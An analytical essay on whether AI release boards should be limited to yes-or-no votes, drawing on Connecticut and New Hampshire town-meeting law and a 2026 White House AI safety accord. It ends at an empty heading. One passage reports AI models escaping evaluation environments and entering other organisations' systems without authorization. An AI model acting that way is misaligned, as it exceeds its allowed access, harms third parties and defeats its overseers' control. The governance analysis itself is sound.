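# Yes-or-no approval without amendment as a rule for AI release boards

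## What a release board decides and what barring amendment means

A release board is a body inside or attached to an AI developer that reviews proposals to deploy a model before deployment. It may be a committee of the company's directors or a group of its staff. Developers have given these boards different powers, and one suggestion for what those powers should be comes from Connecticut town meetings, where a town's voters act as its legislature. As these meetings are usually described, voters decide on a published agenda and can neither change its items nor add new ones. Under the same rule, a release board could only vote yes or no on a proposed release.

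To see what barring amendment would exclude, suppose a developer has built a coding agent, a model that writes software and runs commands on its customers' computers. The head of product submits a four-page proposal to release it on 1 March to all 40,000 of the company's business customers. As safeguards, a filter will block requests for help with breaking into computer systems, and the company will keep logs of all the agent's actions for 30 days. The test evidence is mixed. The model completed 18 of 30 simulated break-ins with the filter off, and outside testers who spent two weeks trying to get round the filter succeeded in 6 of 200 attempts.

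The board could approve the proposal or reject it. It could also change it, for example by limiting the first wave of customers to 500 companies that the developer has vetted, or by keeping the logs for 90 days. It could approve the release on condition that the company first improves the filter until testers get past it no more than once in 200 attempts. It could send the proposal back without a vote and ask why the testers had only two weeks. Or a director could raise a matter that nobody submitted, such as the company's own engineers having used the same model for six weeks with the filter off. The Connecticut rule would stop the board from rewriting the proposal and from taking up the engineers' use of the model. The usual description of the rule does not cover conditional approval or sending a proposal back, so a board that adopted the rule would have to decide whether to allow them.

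### Amendment and new business

The Connecticut description combines two restrictions that can exist separately, one on amending items and one on adding them. At a traditional town meeting in New Hampshire, voters may amend the items on the warrant (the notice that lists the meeting's business) before they vote, but they cannot take a binding vote on anything missing from it. Under California's ballot initiative, a group that collects enough signatures can put a law it has written on the state ballot, but voters can then only approve or reject the text, not amend it.

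A bar on amendment stops a release board from changing a proposal, while a bar on new business stops it from taking up matters that others have not submitted. If the directors could not amend the coding-agent proposal but could put their own motions on the agenda, a director who wanted 500 vetted customers could draft that as a rival proposal. The bar on amendment would then add only some paperwork and perhaps a few weeks' delay. If the directors could instead amend freely but not add business, they could rewrite every term of the release, but they could not take up the engineers' unfiltered use until somebody submitted it. A director might try to attach it to the release proposal as an amendment, so a body with this combination also needs a rule about how far an amendment may stray from the subject.

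### The terms

The terms in brackets are the names political scientists and legislatures use for some of these arrangements. All the examples come from the coding agent.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release board | Any body inside or attached to an AI developer that reviews a proposal to deploy a model before it goes ahead | Five directors meet in February to consider the coding agent. |
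| Drafter ("agenda setter") | The person or team that writes the proposal and decides when to submit it | The head of product settles on 40,000 customers and submits the proposal nine days before the launch date. |
| Yes-or-no rule ("closed rule") | The reviewing body may approve or reject a proposal but not change it | The directors vote on 40,000 customers and 30-day logs exactly as written. |
| Free amendment ("open rule") | The reviewing body may change a proposal in any direction before voting | The directors may lengthen the logs to 90 days or shorten them to seven. |
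| One-way amendment | The reviewing body may change a proposal in one direction only, such as cutting a budget or tightening a safeguard | The directors may lengthen the logs but never shorten them. |
| Agenda right | The power to put an item before the body for decision | A director calls a vote on the engineers' unfiltered use of the model. |
| Fallback | What happens if the body rejects the proposal, such as last year's budget or no release | Customers carry on with the previous model. |
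| Resubmission | Bringing a rejected proposal back, changed or unchanged, for another vote | The head of product returns in April with the same four pages. |
| Conditional approval | Approval that takes effect only if the company makes stated changes | The agent may launch once the company has extended its logs to 90 days. |

How strict a yes-or-no rule is depends a good deal on the procedures around it. If the directors may explain a rejection and the drafter may resubmit within days, a "no" with a note that 90-day logs would be acceptable gets the board much of what an amendment would have. But the drafter still controls the wording and timing, and may come back with 60 days instead. Conditional approval is closer to amendment because the board writes the change. Its weakness is verification. If the head of product also certifies that the company has met the condition, the board has in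 effect approved the release in advance and has to trust that the change follows.

### Two meanings of accountability

Supporters of a yes-or-no rule may say that it makes decisions more accountable, which could refer to either traceability or board control. Traceability means that outsiders can tell who wrote a decision and who approved it. For example, a reporter can establish that the head of product chose 30-day logs and that four of the five directors voted for them. Board control means that the outcome follows the board's judgment rather than the drafter's. If most directors think 500 customers should get the agent, then 500 customers get it.

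Barring amendment makes it clear who wrote the release terms, but it can also produce terms that directors didn't want. Under a yes-or-no vote, the text that takes effect is the one the drafter submitted. Directors who wanted to release an agent to 500 customers may have voted for 40,000 because the only alternative was no release. If they could amend the text freely in a closed meeting, they would get their 500. But if the final terms had eleven changes from the original and somebody later used the agent to break into a hospital's network, nobody outside the meeting could tell who had proposed a particular change, such as keeping shorter logs.

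Neither effect is automatic. A board that amends proposals could have both kinds of accountability if it publishes each change under the name of the director who proposed it. A yes-or-no vote gives outsiders nothing to trace if the company discloses neither the proposal nor the vote, which is a realistic possibility. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, says in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that outsiders struggle to judge how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

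### The White House accord

The powers of such boards have become a practical question because six large developers recently promised to involve one. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies promised to establish. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator would assess it from outside. The fourth layer, above these, would be an independent committee of the board of directors.

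All of this is voluntary. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a means of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The board committee is the part of the accord closest to a release board. In the wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, its task is "to oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors. It must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. Press accounts of the accord mention no power to approve, reject or amend a release. A determined committee might claim authority to delay a launch, since it can hardly ensure a fix without some means of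 insisting on it. But the duty concerns faults that staff and auditors have found, and it does not require anyone to bring the committee a release proposal. The right to receive reports falls short of an agenda right, though it is still useful because the directors would hear from people other than the drafter.

The bar on new business could also keep a board from acting on incidents like those that preceded the accord. Mascellino connects the accord's language about hacking to disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. These incidents happened during testing, when there need not have been a release proposal to consider,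 so directors limited to business submitted by a drafter could have known about all of them and had no item to vote on.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, including the following. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

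The commitment about directors also falls due on 31 January, but its wording is softer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by that date to review its compliance with the accord. Reviewing compliance is different from reviewing a release, so a committee could meet in January, find every control in place, and never see the coding-agent proposal due for launch on 1 March. As reported, the December statement leaves each company free to decide whether its committee votes on releases.

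AI companies currently share no common model for release decisions. OpenAI's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, though the chief executive or a delegate usually decides. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and Stokel-Walker found that its prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

### The arguments on each side

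One argument for a yes-or-no rule is that test evidence applies to the system as submitted. A board that swaps the filter or adds a group of customers during the meeting is approving a product that nobody has tested, and directors who meet a few times a year will seldom know enough to redesign a safeguard well. The rule also makes it hard for either side to avoid responsibility. The drafter cannot claim that the board spoiled a sound proposal, and the directors cannot excuse a doubtful release by pointing to small improvements they made. Because the board will not fix the proposal in the meeting, the drafter has a reason to submit one that deserves to pass. Security staff and auditors who read the proposal beforehand can address their objections to the exact terms the board will vote on. If the board could amend freely, directors under commercial pressure might also remove safeguards that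 the drafter had included.

Opponents of the rule object that it lets the drafter choose the options. The head of product can pick a personal favourite from all the versions that the directors prefer to the fallback. Directors who would have chosen a release to 500 customers, but who prefer 40,000 to no release, end up approving 40,000. The drafter also gains from controlling the timing, because a proposal that arrives nine days before an announced launch is harder to reject, and a rejected proposal can be resubmitted until a tired majority approves it. The drafter learns little from a bare "no" about what would have passed. Bargaining would probably continue in private calls before submission, where directors could win changes that no record shows, and decisions would then lose some of the traceability that was a reason for adopting the rule. When a release goes wrong, the directors would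 share the blame for terms that they had no power to change.

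## Connecticut town meetings: what the law forbids and what it allows

State law limits a Connecticut town meeting to the subjects in its published notice, but voters can generally amend a proposal on one of those subjects. The usual description of these meetings is therefore right about new business and largely wrong about amendment. On budgets, the law lets the meeting cut a proposed figure but not raise it. Voters are limited to yes or no when a question goes from the meeting to a ballot, which is how most towns that put the budget to their voters now decide it. Towns can change these rules in their charters, or basic laws, and some have changed them substantially.

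### How far a meeting may stray from its notice

The restriction on new business comes from section 7-3 of the General Statutes. At least five days before a meeting, the selectmen (the town's elected executive board) must post a notice, called a warning, and publish it in a newspaper. The warning must specify the meeting's purposes. According to the notes on court rulings that the Connecticut General Assembly publishes with the statutes, a meeting without a proper warning is not legal. The rule protects people who read the notice and decided to stay home.

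A meeting can still take actions on its subject that the warning did not spell out. In one case, the warning was for voters to consider a water company's proposition about laying a water main. The meeting voted to contract with the company for the work, and the court held that the warning covered that vote. But in another case, the warning was for voters to decide what to do about adding a room to a school. The meeting rescinded earlier votes authorising an addition, and the court held that the warning had not given notice of this. A contract is a foreseeable result of considering a company's offer, but a resident who supported the school addition could have read the second warning without realising that the project was at risk.

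If a release board adopted the same rule, the directors' freedom to change a proposal would depend heavily on how the drafter worded the notice. "Release of the coding agent" would leave them room to consider releasing it to 500 customers instead of 40,000. A notice that set out every term might leave them less room.

Under Section 7-7, town meetings follow "standard parliamentary practice" unless another law provides otherwise, and towns may adopt their own rules of order. Standard practice lets members move amendments that concern the same subject as the motion. On ordinary business, a Connecticut meeting is therefore similar to a traditional one in New Hampshire.

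### Budgets: the meeting may cut but not add

Connecticut law restricts how voters can amend a town's budget. In towns with a board of finance, section 7-344 requires that six-member board to prepare the budget. The board must hold a public hearing at least two weeks before the annual town meeting, and anyone at the hearing may ask it to recommend or reject a particular item. It then publishes its estimates and submits them to the meeting. According to the Connecticut General Assembly, voters may make the appropriations they think advisable, but they may not exceed the amount the board recommended for any purpose or fund a purpose it did not recommend.

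This one-way amendment is a good check on a drafter that wants to spend more than the voters do, but almost no check on one that wants to spend less. Suppose most voters at a meeting want to spend $10 million on roads. If the board of finance recommends $11 million, the voters can cut the figure to $10 million. If the board recommends $9 million, they can approve no more than that.

Courts have ruled that a frugal board cannot prevent a town or its officers from carrying out a duty required by statute by refusing to make an estimate. They have also ruled that if the board makes no recommendations at all, the annual meeting may make the appropriations itself.

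If a release board could only tighten proposals, it could not correct an overcautious draft. That bias may be acceptable for a board whose main worry is a release that goes too far. The harder problem is deciding what counts as tightening, since a board can't simply compare dollar amounts as a town meeting can with a budget. Keeping the agent's logs for 90 days instead of 30 helps the developer investigate misuse, but it also means holding customers' data for longer, which a director could reasonably call a looser safeguard.

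### How a question reaches a yes-or-no ballot

Section 7-7 provides two ways to move an item from the town meeting to a ballot. Voters can petition for a ballot at least 24 hours before the meeting, with signatures from 200 people or 10 percent of those qualified to vote, whichever is fewer. The selectmen can also send an item to a ballot on their own initiative, at least five days before the meeting. After a petition, voters still discuss the item at the meeting, but the moderator then adjourns the meeting, and the town votes seven to fourteen days later. The town clerk phrases the item as a yes-or-no question.

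The meeting may or may not have changed the proposal before it goes to the ballot. Under Town of Griswold ordinances, the budget goes to the ballot with any reductions the meeting has made. Under another charter, published in the online code library eCode360, the annual meeting considers the budget without voting on it, and voters there can change only the date of the referendum.

Budget referendums have become more common in Connecticut. *Connecticut Municipal Budget Adoption Experiences FY 2013-2014* (2014), a state survey by the Connecticut Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, counted 74 municipalities that adopted their budgets at a town meeting in 2000 and 44 in 2013. Over the same period, the number using a referendum rose from 48 to 75. Most of the rest left the decision to a council. Some towns, such as Warren, still adopt their budgets at a meeting. Warren's May 2026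 meeting approved the selectmen's budget by 63 votes to 17, according to the Town of Warren's *Town Meeting Results* (2026).

In 2023, Ridgefield voters ended the town meeting's power to reduce or delete any line of the budget. Connecticut Election History records that the question passed by 4,162 votes to 1,738. The same question also raised the number of signatures for some spending petitions and sent petitioned spending of more than $3 million to a referendum. Voters had to accept or reject all three changes together, so the result does not measure support for ending amendments alone. By May 2026 the ballot asked whether to approve the "recommendation of the Board of Finance", and the Town of Ridgefield's *Budget Referendum Results* (2026) show 1,424 votes to 724 in favour of the town's share of the budget and 1,351 to 805 in favour of the schools' share.

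### Three charters

Brookfield's charter, as published by eCode360, lets voters at a town meeting reduce or delete budget items only if at least 4 percent of the town's registered electors are present. They may never increase an item. If fewer attend, the budget goes to referendum as the board of finance wrote it. The threshold keeps a handful of people from cutting the town's budget, but it also gives the board more power when attendance is low.

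Woodbridge has a similar threshold, but its town meeting can raise a budget item as well as cut it. According to the charter on eCode360, the board of finance's figure for each item takes effect automatically unless at least 250 people vote on a change and 60 percent of them support it. The meeting cannot raise an item above the amount in the original request for funds. Any ten members of the town meeting can file such a request with the board by 1 February. Unlike the state's general rule, this gives voters some protection against a board that proposes too little, provided that someone requested the money in time.

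Wilton's charter, published on eCode360, sets different rules for different kinds of decision. The annual meeting may reduce the budget but not increase it. When a department's request for extra money during the year goes to a special meeting, voters cannot change the amount, but they can attach modifications consistent with the notice and the purpose of the request, which is close to conditional approval. Bonds follow the strict rule that is usually said to apply to every Connecticut town meeting. Only the selectmen may propose a bond, the meeting may not amend the proposal, and the town then votes for or against it.

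Wilton's May 2026 meeting illustrates both the bond rule and the budget rule. Good Morning Wilton reported nine bond proposals, including $300,000 for four outdoor pickleball courts and $2 million for road restoration. A resident who thought two courts were enough could vote only for four or none. Paul Burnham, a former member of the board of finance, argued that the town should pay for road work from the selectmen's capital budget instead of borrowing, but said he would vote for the road bond anyway. His position is a small example of how a drafter can win support from someone who would have written the proposal differently.

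Voters could amend the budget itself, but none of the roughly 100 people who attended moved an amendment, even though some criticised the selectmen's spending and promised to vote no. A reader who commented on the article thought that residents had not known how, because they would have needed to know which category they could legally reduce, choose an amount, and phrase a motion on the spot. Directors handed a four-page release proposal might have the same trouble. A right to amend is more useful to people who have had time, and perhaps staff, to prepare an amendment.

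### Weston in 2024: who redrafts after a rejection

In Weston, voters at the annual budget meeting can change the budgets only if there is a quorum of 130. Fewer attended in 2018, and Weston Today's *No Quorum for ATBM* (2018) reported that the budgets would go unmodified to an up-or-down vote. For years this was the normal outcome. But in April 2024, 383 people came on the first evening and 263 on the second, according to *What Happened at the ATBM*, a letter in Weston Today from two members of the board of finance. Voters cut $313,081 from the town's operating budget and $1,056,171 from its capital budget, which pays for projects such as buildings and sidewalks.

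Both budgets then went to a ballot. The reduced operating budget passed 725 to 706, but Weston Today's *Town Votes Yes, Yes, and ?* reported that the reduced capital budget tied 716 to 716.

People in Weston disagreed about what should happen after a tie. According to Inside Investigator's *Weston charter at center of budget controversy*, some residents pointed to a section of the charter that calls for another vote on the same question. The town's lawyer, Nicholas Bamonte, replied that this section did not govern the annual budget, which needs a majority to pass. He therefore considered a tie a rejection, which sends the budget back to the board of finance.

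The board followed that advice and voted four to three to rewrite the budget. It restored $225,000 for sidewalks, $150,000 for engineering and planning, and $75,000 for a study of school lighting, according to Weston Today's *New Proposal, New Referendum Set*. It left out $606,171 for work on replacing an annex to the town hall. The new version passed 780 to 745, Weston Today reported in *Capital Referendum Passes*.

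| Weston's capital budget, 2024 | Total | Result at the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| The board of finance's first version | $3,886,646 | Never reached the ballot |
| The version reduced by the April meeting | $2,830,475 | 716 to 716 |
| The board's second version | $3,280,475 | 780 to 745 in favour |

The board got back about 43 percent of what the meeting had cut. This was not necessarily bad, since the referendum drew several times as many people as the meeting and half of them had voted against the reduced version. But on the residents' reading of the charter, the town would have voted again on $2,830,475, and the board would have had no chance to restore anything. The right to amend lasted only until the first failed ballot, after which the drafter again controlled the text. A release board that may amend a proposal would also need to decide whether, if the directors' amended version fails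 to win a majority, the directors vote on it again or the head of product writes a new one.

Weston's voters have used their power less since then. In 2025 they again had a quorum but voted down motions to cut more than a dozen items, according to Weston Today's *Budgets Approved at ATBM*. In 2026 the budgets came out of the meeting unchanged. The board may have proposed budgets that voters liked better, perhaps because it remembered 2024, or fewer people who wanted cuts may have attended.

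### When silence counts as approval

Some towns require a minimum turnout before a "no" result has any effect. In Wilton, the budget takes effect unless at least 15 percent of electors vote and most of those voting reject it. Canton has also had a turnout rule. In 2023, more people there voted against the budget than for it, but it passed automatically because only 7 percent of registered voters took part, according to Valley Press Extra.

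Bloomfield, where a council adopts the budget, has a stricter rule for rejecting it. According to the Town of Bloomfield's *FY 2026 Budget Referendum* (2025), rejection in the 2025 referendum required a majority and at least 2,296 "no" votes, or 15 percent of registered voters. Residents cast 1,987 votes against the budget and 411 in favour (Town of Bloomfield, 2025). Opponents won 83 percent of the vote but fell 309 votes short of the minimum, so under that rule the budget stood.

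In towns with such rules, a weak or poorly attended vote means that the drafter's proposal takes effect, whereas elsewhere in Connecticut the drafter has to try again after a failed vote. A release board would have a similar rule if a model launched on the planned date unless enough directors met and objected. A developer could adopt that rule almost by accident, for instance by giving its board ten days to respond and treating no response as consent. This default would matter more than whether the directors could amend the proposal.

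### What voters can do without the drafter

Voters can set some of the agenda themselves. Under section 7-1, twenty inhabitants qualified to vote can require the selectmen to call a special meeting within 21 days. A town may raise the number to fifty by ordinance. The selectmen can refuse if the purpose is unlawful, improper or frivolous, and one court found that an application for a meeting about a town planner's dismissal was not proper. Otherwise the selectmen must call the meeting, and courts can order them to do so.

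In early April 2021, Simsbury's board of finance decided not to send a land deal known as the Meadowood project to a townwide referendum. Connecticut Public (2021) reported that a citizens' petition then brought the deal to a town meeting and on to the ballot within days. A drafter has much less power to keep an item off the agenda when other people can put it there. Charters can limit the right to petition, however. In Brookfield, a petition needs the signatures of 3 percent of electors, and a petitioned meeting cannot spend or borrow money without the board of finance's approval.

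A release board that barred amendments could still copy this part of Connecticut law. If any two directors could require a meeting within three weeks, they could bring up the engineers' unfiltered use of the coding agent without waiting for the head of product to submit it. Whether they could also propose their own release terms would depend on whether the rule worked like Simsbury's or Brookfield's.

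The other counterweight lets voters show the drafter why they rejected a budget. A plain "no" could mean that voters wanted to spend less or more, so section 7-344 allows a machine ballot to include a question on whether the budget is too high or too low. The answers do not bind the board of finance. The Town of Brookfield's *Notice of Annual Town Meeting* (2024) includes a middle option in its question, which is whether an operating budget of $34,509,000 is too high, adequate or too low. Wilton offers two kinds of "no" in the vote itself, one for each direction, and adds them together when deciding whether the budget has failed. People who want a larger budget and people who want a smaller one can therefore defeat it together, but the board can at least see how they divided.

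This works tolerably well for a single total. It gives the board a direction but not an amount, and it does not identify which part of the budget voters disliked. A similar question about a release proposal would have to cover each term that directors might object to: the number of customers, the filter, the logs and the testing. It would be simpler to let the directors write down what they would accept.

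### What repeated votes reveal

Most budgets pass on the first vote. In 2013, 142 of Connecticut's 169 municipalities adopted a budget on the first vote, 14 needed two votes, and 13 needed three or more. In 2015, 149 adopted one on the first vote and eight needed at least three, according to the Connecticut Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations' *Connecticut Municipal Budget Adoption Experiences FY 2015-2016* (2016).

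The statewide figure overstates how often budgets pass at referendum, because it includes councils voting on budgets they may have helped write. In 2013, 56 of the 75 municipalities that used a referendum passed their budgets on the first vote, or about 75 percent, compared with about 91 percent of all other municipalities. Voters rejected the first proposal in about one in four referendum towns, which is often enough for a board of finance to take the possibility seriously.

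Canterbury needed five votes that year, the first on 30 May and the last on 12 November, more than four months after the fiscal year began. Long contests still happen. The Town of Bolton announced that its voters had rejected a budget for the fourth time on 15 July 2025, by 625 votes to 522. Windsor Locks took five attempts in the same year.

Granby's three votes in 2026 show more of the bargaining, because the Granby Drummer's *Granby budget passes on third vote as budget battles flare across state* gives the proposed rise in the tax rate for each vote. The board of finance had cut the rise from 2.86 to 2.40 percent before the first public hearing. Voters rejected 2.40 percent by a wide margin and 1.93 percent by a smaller one, then accepted 0.76 percent by 1,425 votes to 1,026. In total, the board cut its planned property tax revenue by $900,000, including $700,000 after the first rejection.

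Granby's votes are good evidence that a body limited to yes or no can move the drafter a long way if it is willing to refuse more than once. By the third vote, the board had dropped more than two-thirds of the increase it first put to the ballot. The votes are weaker evidence that Granby's voters got the budget they wanted. If only the tax rate mattered, and roughly the same people voted each time, the largest increase a majority would have accepted was between 0.76 and 1.93 percent. The ballots cannot narrow that range or establish that the tax rate was the main issue, and the newspaper reported that most public comment had been about education. A meeting with the power to amend could have voted on particular items and amounts, as Weston's did.

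A budget can also pass after several votes because its opponents got tired. Columbia's budget went to a ballot in 2026 because voters petitioned for one (Town of Columbia, *Annual Town Budget Meeting*, 2026). The Town of Columbia's *Election Results* (2026) record a rejection by 917 votes to 400 in May, a second by 658 to 564 in early June, and approval by 739 to 486 on 30 June, the last day of the fiscal year. Turnout was 32 percent in the first vote and 29 percent in the other two. The board may have made generous concessions, but the same tallies could result from voters changing their minds because the deadline was close. Anyone judging a release board by how often it said no would have the same problem, and would need to compare the successive proposals as well as the votes.

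Approval on the first vote is also hard to interpret. The board of finance may have written a budget that most people liked, or trimmed it in advance to avoid a defeat, as Granby's tried to do. Voters had influence in both cases. But they may instead have thought the budget too large and approved it because they preferred it to the fallback, which would mean the drafter had the influence. The 142 municipalities in the 2013 survey would include all three cases.

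Comparing spending across towns with different rules would be more informative, but towns choose their own rules. A town might keep its power to cut the budget because its residents are thrifty, in which case its low spending would be weak evidence of the rule's effect. A drafter's gain from a yes-or-no vote is easier to measure when the fallback varies from place to place for reasons unrelated to what voters want.

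## New Hampshire ballot towns: what happens when a meeting may rewrite proposals

About a third of New Hampshire's towns have split their annual meeting into two stages under a 1995 law known as SB 2 (Senate Bill 2). Voters who attend the first stage, the deliberative session, can debate and amend each proposal but cannot pass or defeat it. About a month later, all the town's voters decide by ballot, voting only yes or no on the wording left by the session. Small groups have used these sessions to strip the substance from proposals they disliked or reverse their meaning. These cases are a serious argument for barring amendment, though most of the damage came from letting one group rewrite what a much larger group would vote on.

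The law's supporters wanted more people to take part. Fast-growing towns had outgrown their meetings, and Merrimack once had to link half a dozen halls by closed-circuit television. By March 2024, 67 towns with 292,000 voters used SB 2, while 148 towns with 214,000 voters kept the traditional meeting, according to Valley News (2024). The deliberative session was meant to preserve citizens' chance to debate and change proposals.

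### Who attends the first session

Few people attend the meetings that can rewrite proposals. The Monadnock Ledger-Transcript found that recent sessions in three towns drew less than 3 percent of registered voters: 26 people in Bennington, about 50 in Rindge and 96 in New Ipswich. In New Ipswich, which has about 3,700 registered voters, a majority of 49 at the session could have rewritten any proposal.

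Ballot turnout is several times higher. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that in five other SB 2 towns, between 13.9 percent (Belmont) and 42.4 percent (Gilmanton) of registered voters cast ballots on the proposals. The comparison is rough because the attendance and ballot figures come from different towns and probably different years. Better figures are hard to find. *Town meeting or ballot vote?* (Scheinblum, 2024) explains that towns do not report attendance to any central body, and some leave it out of their minutes.

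A contentious proposal can still draw a large turnout. The Andover Beacon's *KRSD Constituents Turn Out to Vote On Spending Cap* reported that a record 1,556 people voted at a school district's session in 2025, after petitioners proposed a cap on its budget, and that 92 percent of voters opposed the cap. But those voters knew about the cap in advance. An amendment moved at the session isn't in the published warrant, so people who like a proposal as written may see no reason to attend.

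### From "To see" to "not"

The items on a New Hampshire warrant, called articles, traditionally begin with the words "To see if the town will vote". In 2007, petitioners in Barrington submitted an article requiring private investors, rather than taxpayers, to pay for roads, sewers and other infrastructure in a town centre district. Voters at the deliberative session deleted everything after "To see", so only those two words went on the ballot and neither a yes nor a no would decide anything.

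Two of the petitioners sued and lost. They argued that an amendment had to stay within an article's subject, and that an amendment leaving the article with no subject did not. Writing for a unanimous state supreme court in *Grant v. Town of Barrington*, Hicks (2008) replied that the notice rule only stops a session from adding subjects that the warrant did not announce. The warrant had already notified anyone interested in who paid for the town centre. Hicks added that a session could already cut a spending item to zero, which equally deprives ballot voters of a meaningful choice.

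The court's account of notice is persuasive as applied to people who might oppose a surprise addition, but much less so as applied to a supporter who planned to vote yes in March and had no warning that the article might have lost its content by then.

Other towns soon copied Barrington, and in 2011 the legislature acted to limit such amendments. An early draft of the bill from the New Hampshire General Court (2011) would have barred amendments that "delete the substance of the original subject matter". The version that became law bars only those that "eliminate the subject matter", and it exempts changes to dollar amounts. It protects proposals much less, because a session can keep a subject while discarding everything the sponsor wanted to do about it.

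The law took effect on 4 February 2011, and Exeter held its deliberative session the next day. Petitioners had submitted an article to establish an official budget committee, and the session changed it to say that the town "will not establish" one. The session also rewrote a second article, on electing the new committee's members, so that the town would instead appoint people to its existing advisory committee. New Hampshire Municipal Association's *What the deliberative session may 'not' do* notes that the town would get no official committee whether voters approved or rejected the amended first article. A superior court judge ruled that making an article meaningless amounted to eliminating its subject and ordered a special town meeting to act on both articles again.

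In 2016, petitioners in Exeter proposed a non-binding ballot article declaring that voters had no confidence in a school official. Those at the first session deleted the word "no", which turned the article into a declaration of support. Voters who lacked confidence in the official could still vote against the amended text, but the petitioners would have had to campaign against their own article. Its defeat would also have been a weaker statement than the one they wanted, since some people might have voted no because they thought the question had become silly.

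### What the 2011 law still permits

A session may still reverse a proposal if the amendment stays on the subject. In Deerfield, petitioners proposed that voters elect the police chief and the welfare director, at set salaries. The session replaced both articles with advisory statements that the jobs should remain appointed. The state supreme court upheld the changes in 2017, according to the New Hampshire Municipal Association's *SB2 Deliberative Session Amendments did not "Eliminate Subject Matter"*. The amended articles were still about how the town fills the two jobs, but Deerfield's voters could not use them to create an elected police chief, just as Exeter's voters could not create a budget committee. The 2011 Exeter decision, which bound only the parties to that case, is hard to reconcile with this one.

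Harriet Cady, who brought the Deerfield case, told the Concord Monitor that the court was wrong. Barton Mayer, the town's lawyer, doubted that anyone could write an unequivocal rule about which changes are close enough to the original. A release board that allowed only "relevant" amendments would face the same difficulty.

Sessions can also change any sum of money, even to zero. Only wording that a statute prescribes is safe from amendment, and a session may still change what the statute leaves blank. In New Boston in 2025, the moderator told voters they could not amend a petition for a cap on tax increases, so it went to the ballot with the petitioners' figure of 2 percent. A superior court later held that voters had the right to change the figure, as the New Hampshire Municipal Association's *Voters at a SB 2 Deliberative Session May Amend the Unprescribed Portions* explains. On that reading,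 a session could presumably make a tax cap meaningless by setting it at 50 percent.

Legislators have tried to close these gaps. A 2016 bill would have stopped sessions from changing a petitioned article's intent, but the current statute contains no such rule. A newer bill would protect a petitioned article's "purpose". It passed the House 187 to 162 in January 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in March, according to New Hampshire General Court's *HB173 (2026) Detail* (2025).

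Both bills single out petitions, with some reason. Select boards, the equivalent of Connecticut's selectmen, draft most articles, but the disputes in Barrington, Exeter and Deerfield all concerned articles submitted by other residents. Lawsuits are a biased sample, since a select board is unlikely to sue its own town over an amendment. Still, these cases show that amendment can weaken the people who challenge the usual drafter, as well as the drafter. If a director put the engineers' unfiltered use of the coding agent on the agenda, and a staff committee could reword the item to endorse the practice before the board voted, the director's right to put items on the agenda would mean very little.

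It is unclear how often sessions do this, as nobody appears to have counted. David Tower, who moderated Rindge's meetings from 1972 to 2016, told the Ledger-Transcript that amendments there had never had such a large effect. But Valley News describes mischief as common, with sessions cutting spending items to one dollar or reversing an article by changing a word or two.

### Is amendment to blame?

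The case for barring amendment is that sponsors should get an answer to the question they asked. When a session rewrites an article, the ballot result does not show whether the town wanted the original. Outsiders may also blame the wrong people for the text. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Official Ballot*, the statute that governs SB 2 towns, the ballot carries the amended wording but does not have to show the original or identify who changed it. A voter could easily assume that Exeter's petitioners had collected signatures to declare their confidence in the official.

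At a traditional meeting, the same amendment would do much less harm. *Robert's Rules of Order*, the standard American manual of procedure, allows members to change a motion of censure into a motion of thanks, which is close to what happened in Exeter in 2016. A majority that wants to thank an officer would have defeated the censure anyway, so the power to amend hardly changes the result. In an SB 2 town, the majority at the session may be a tiny minority of the people who vote on the ballot, and it can remove an option that most of those voters would have chosen.

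The manual forbids an amendment that merely turns a "yes" into a "no", as Exeter's "will not establish" did. In an ordinary club this rule prevents a confusing vote, but in Exeter it would have preserved the voters' only chance to create the committee.

The main problem is therefore that a different, smaller body can amend a proposal when the larger one cannot undo the change. How much the larger body can undo depends on what takes effect if it votes no. In 2015, 248 people at the Mascenic school district's deliberative session cut its budget from $19.3 million to $17.7 million. Voters rejected the reduced budget at the ballot, and a default budget of about $19 million took effect, the Ledger-Transcript reported. A default budget is roughly last year's budget, adjusted for existing obligations and one-time costs, and the session cannot amend it. Voters could not choose the original $19.3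 million, but they reversed most of the cut by voting no.

Petitioners have no such protection, because when voters reject a new proposal that the meeting has gutted, usually nothing changes. The default budget is also an imperfect check on the drafter, since the governing body calculates it in most towns. The statutory formula sometimes sets the default above the proposed budget, and people who want to spend less then have to vote yes on the proposal.

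Some problems remain even when one body both amends and decides. Suppose a director moves that the company stop the engineers' unfiltered use of the agent. The other directors could amend the motion to request a study instead, then pass it unanimously. They would have refused to stop the practice without anyone voting on record against stopping it. A yes-or-no rule would prevent this. So would a narrower rule that lets the sponsor require a vote on the original wording, and directors could still improve ordinary proposals.

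A company could also recreate New Hampshire's two stages without meaning to. Three directors might meet the head of product in advance and agree to remove the security team's request for 90-day logs. If the full board then sees only the edited proposal, most directors will be voting like New Hampshire's ballot voters, with no way to restore the request. Letting the full board choose between the two versions would fix this without a ban on amendment.

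### The Massachusetts rule on scope

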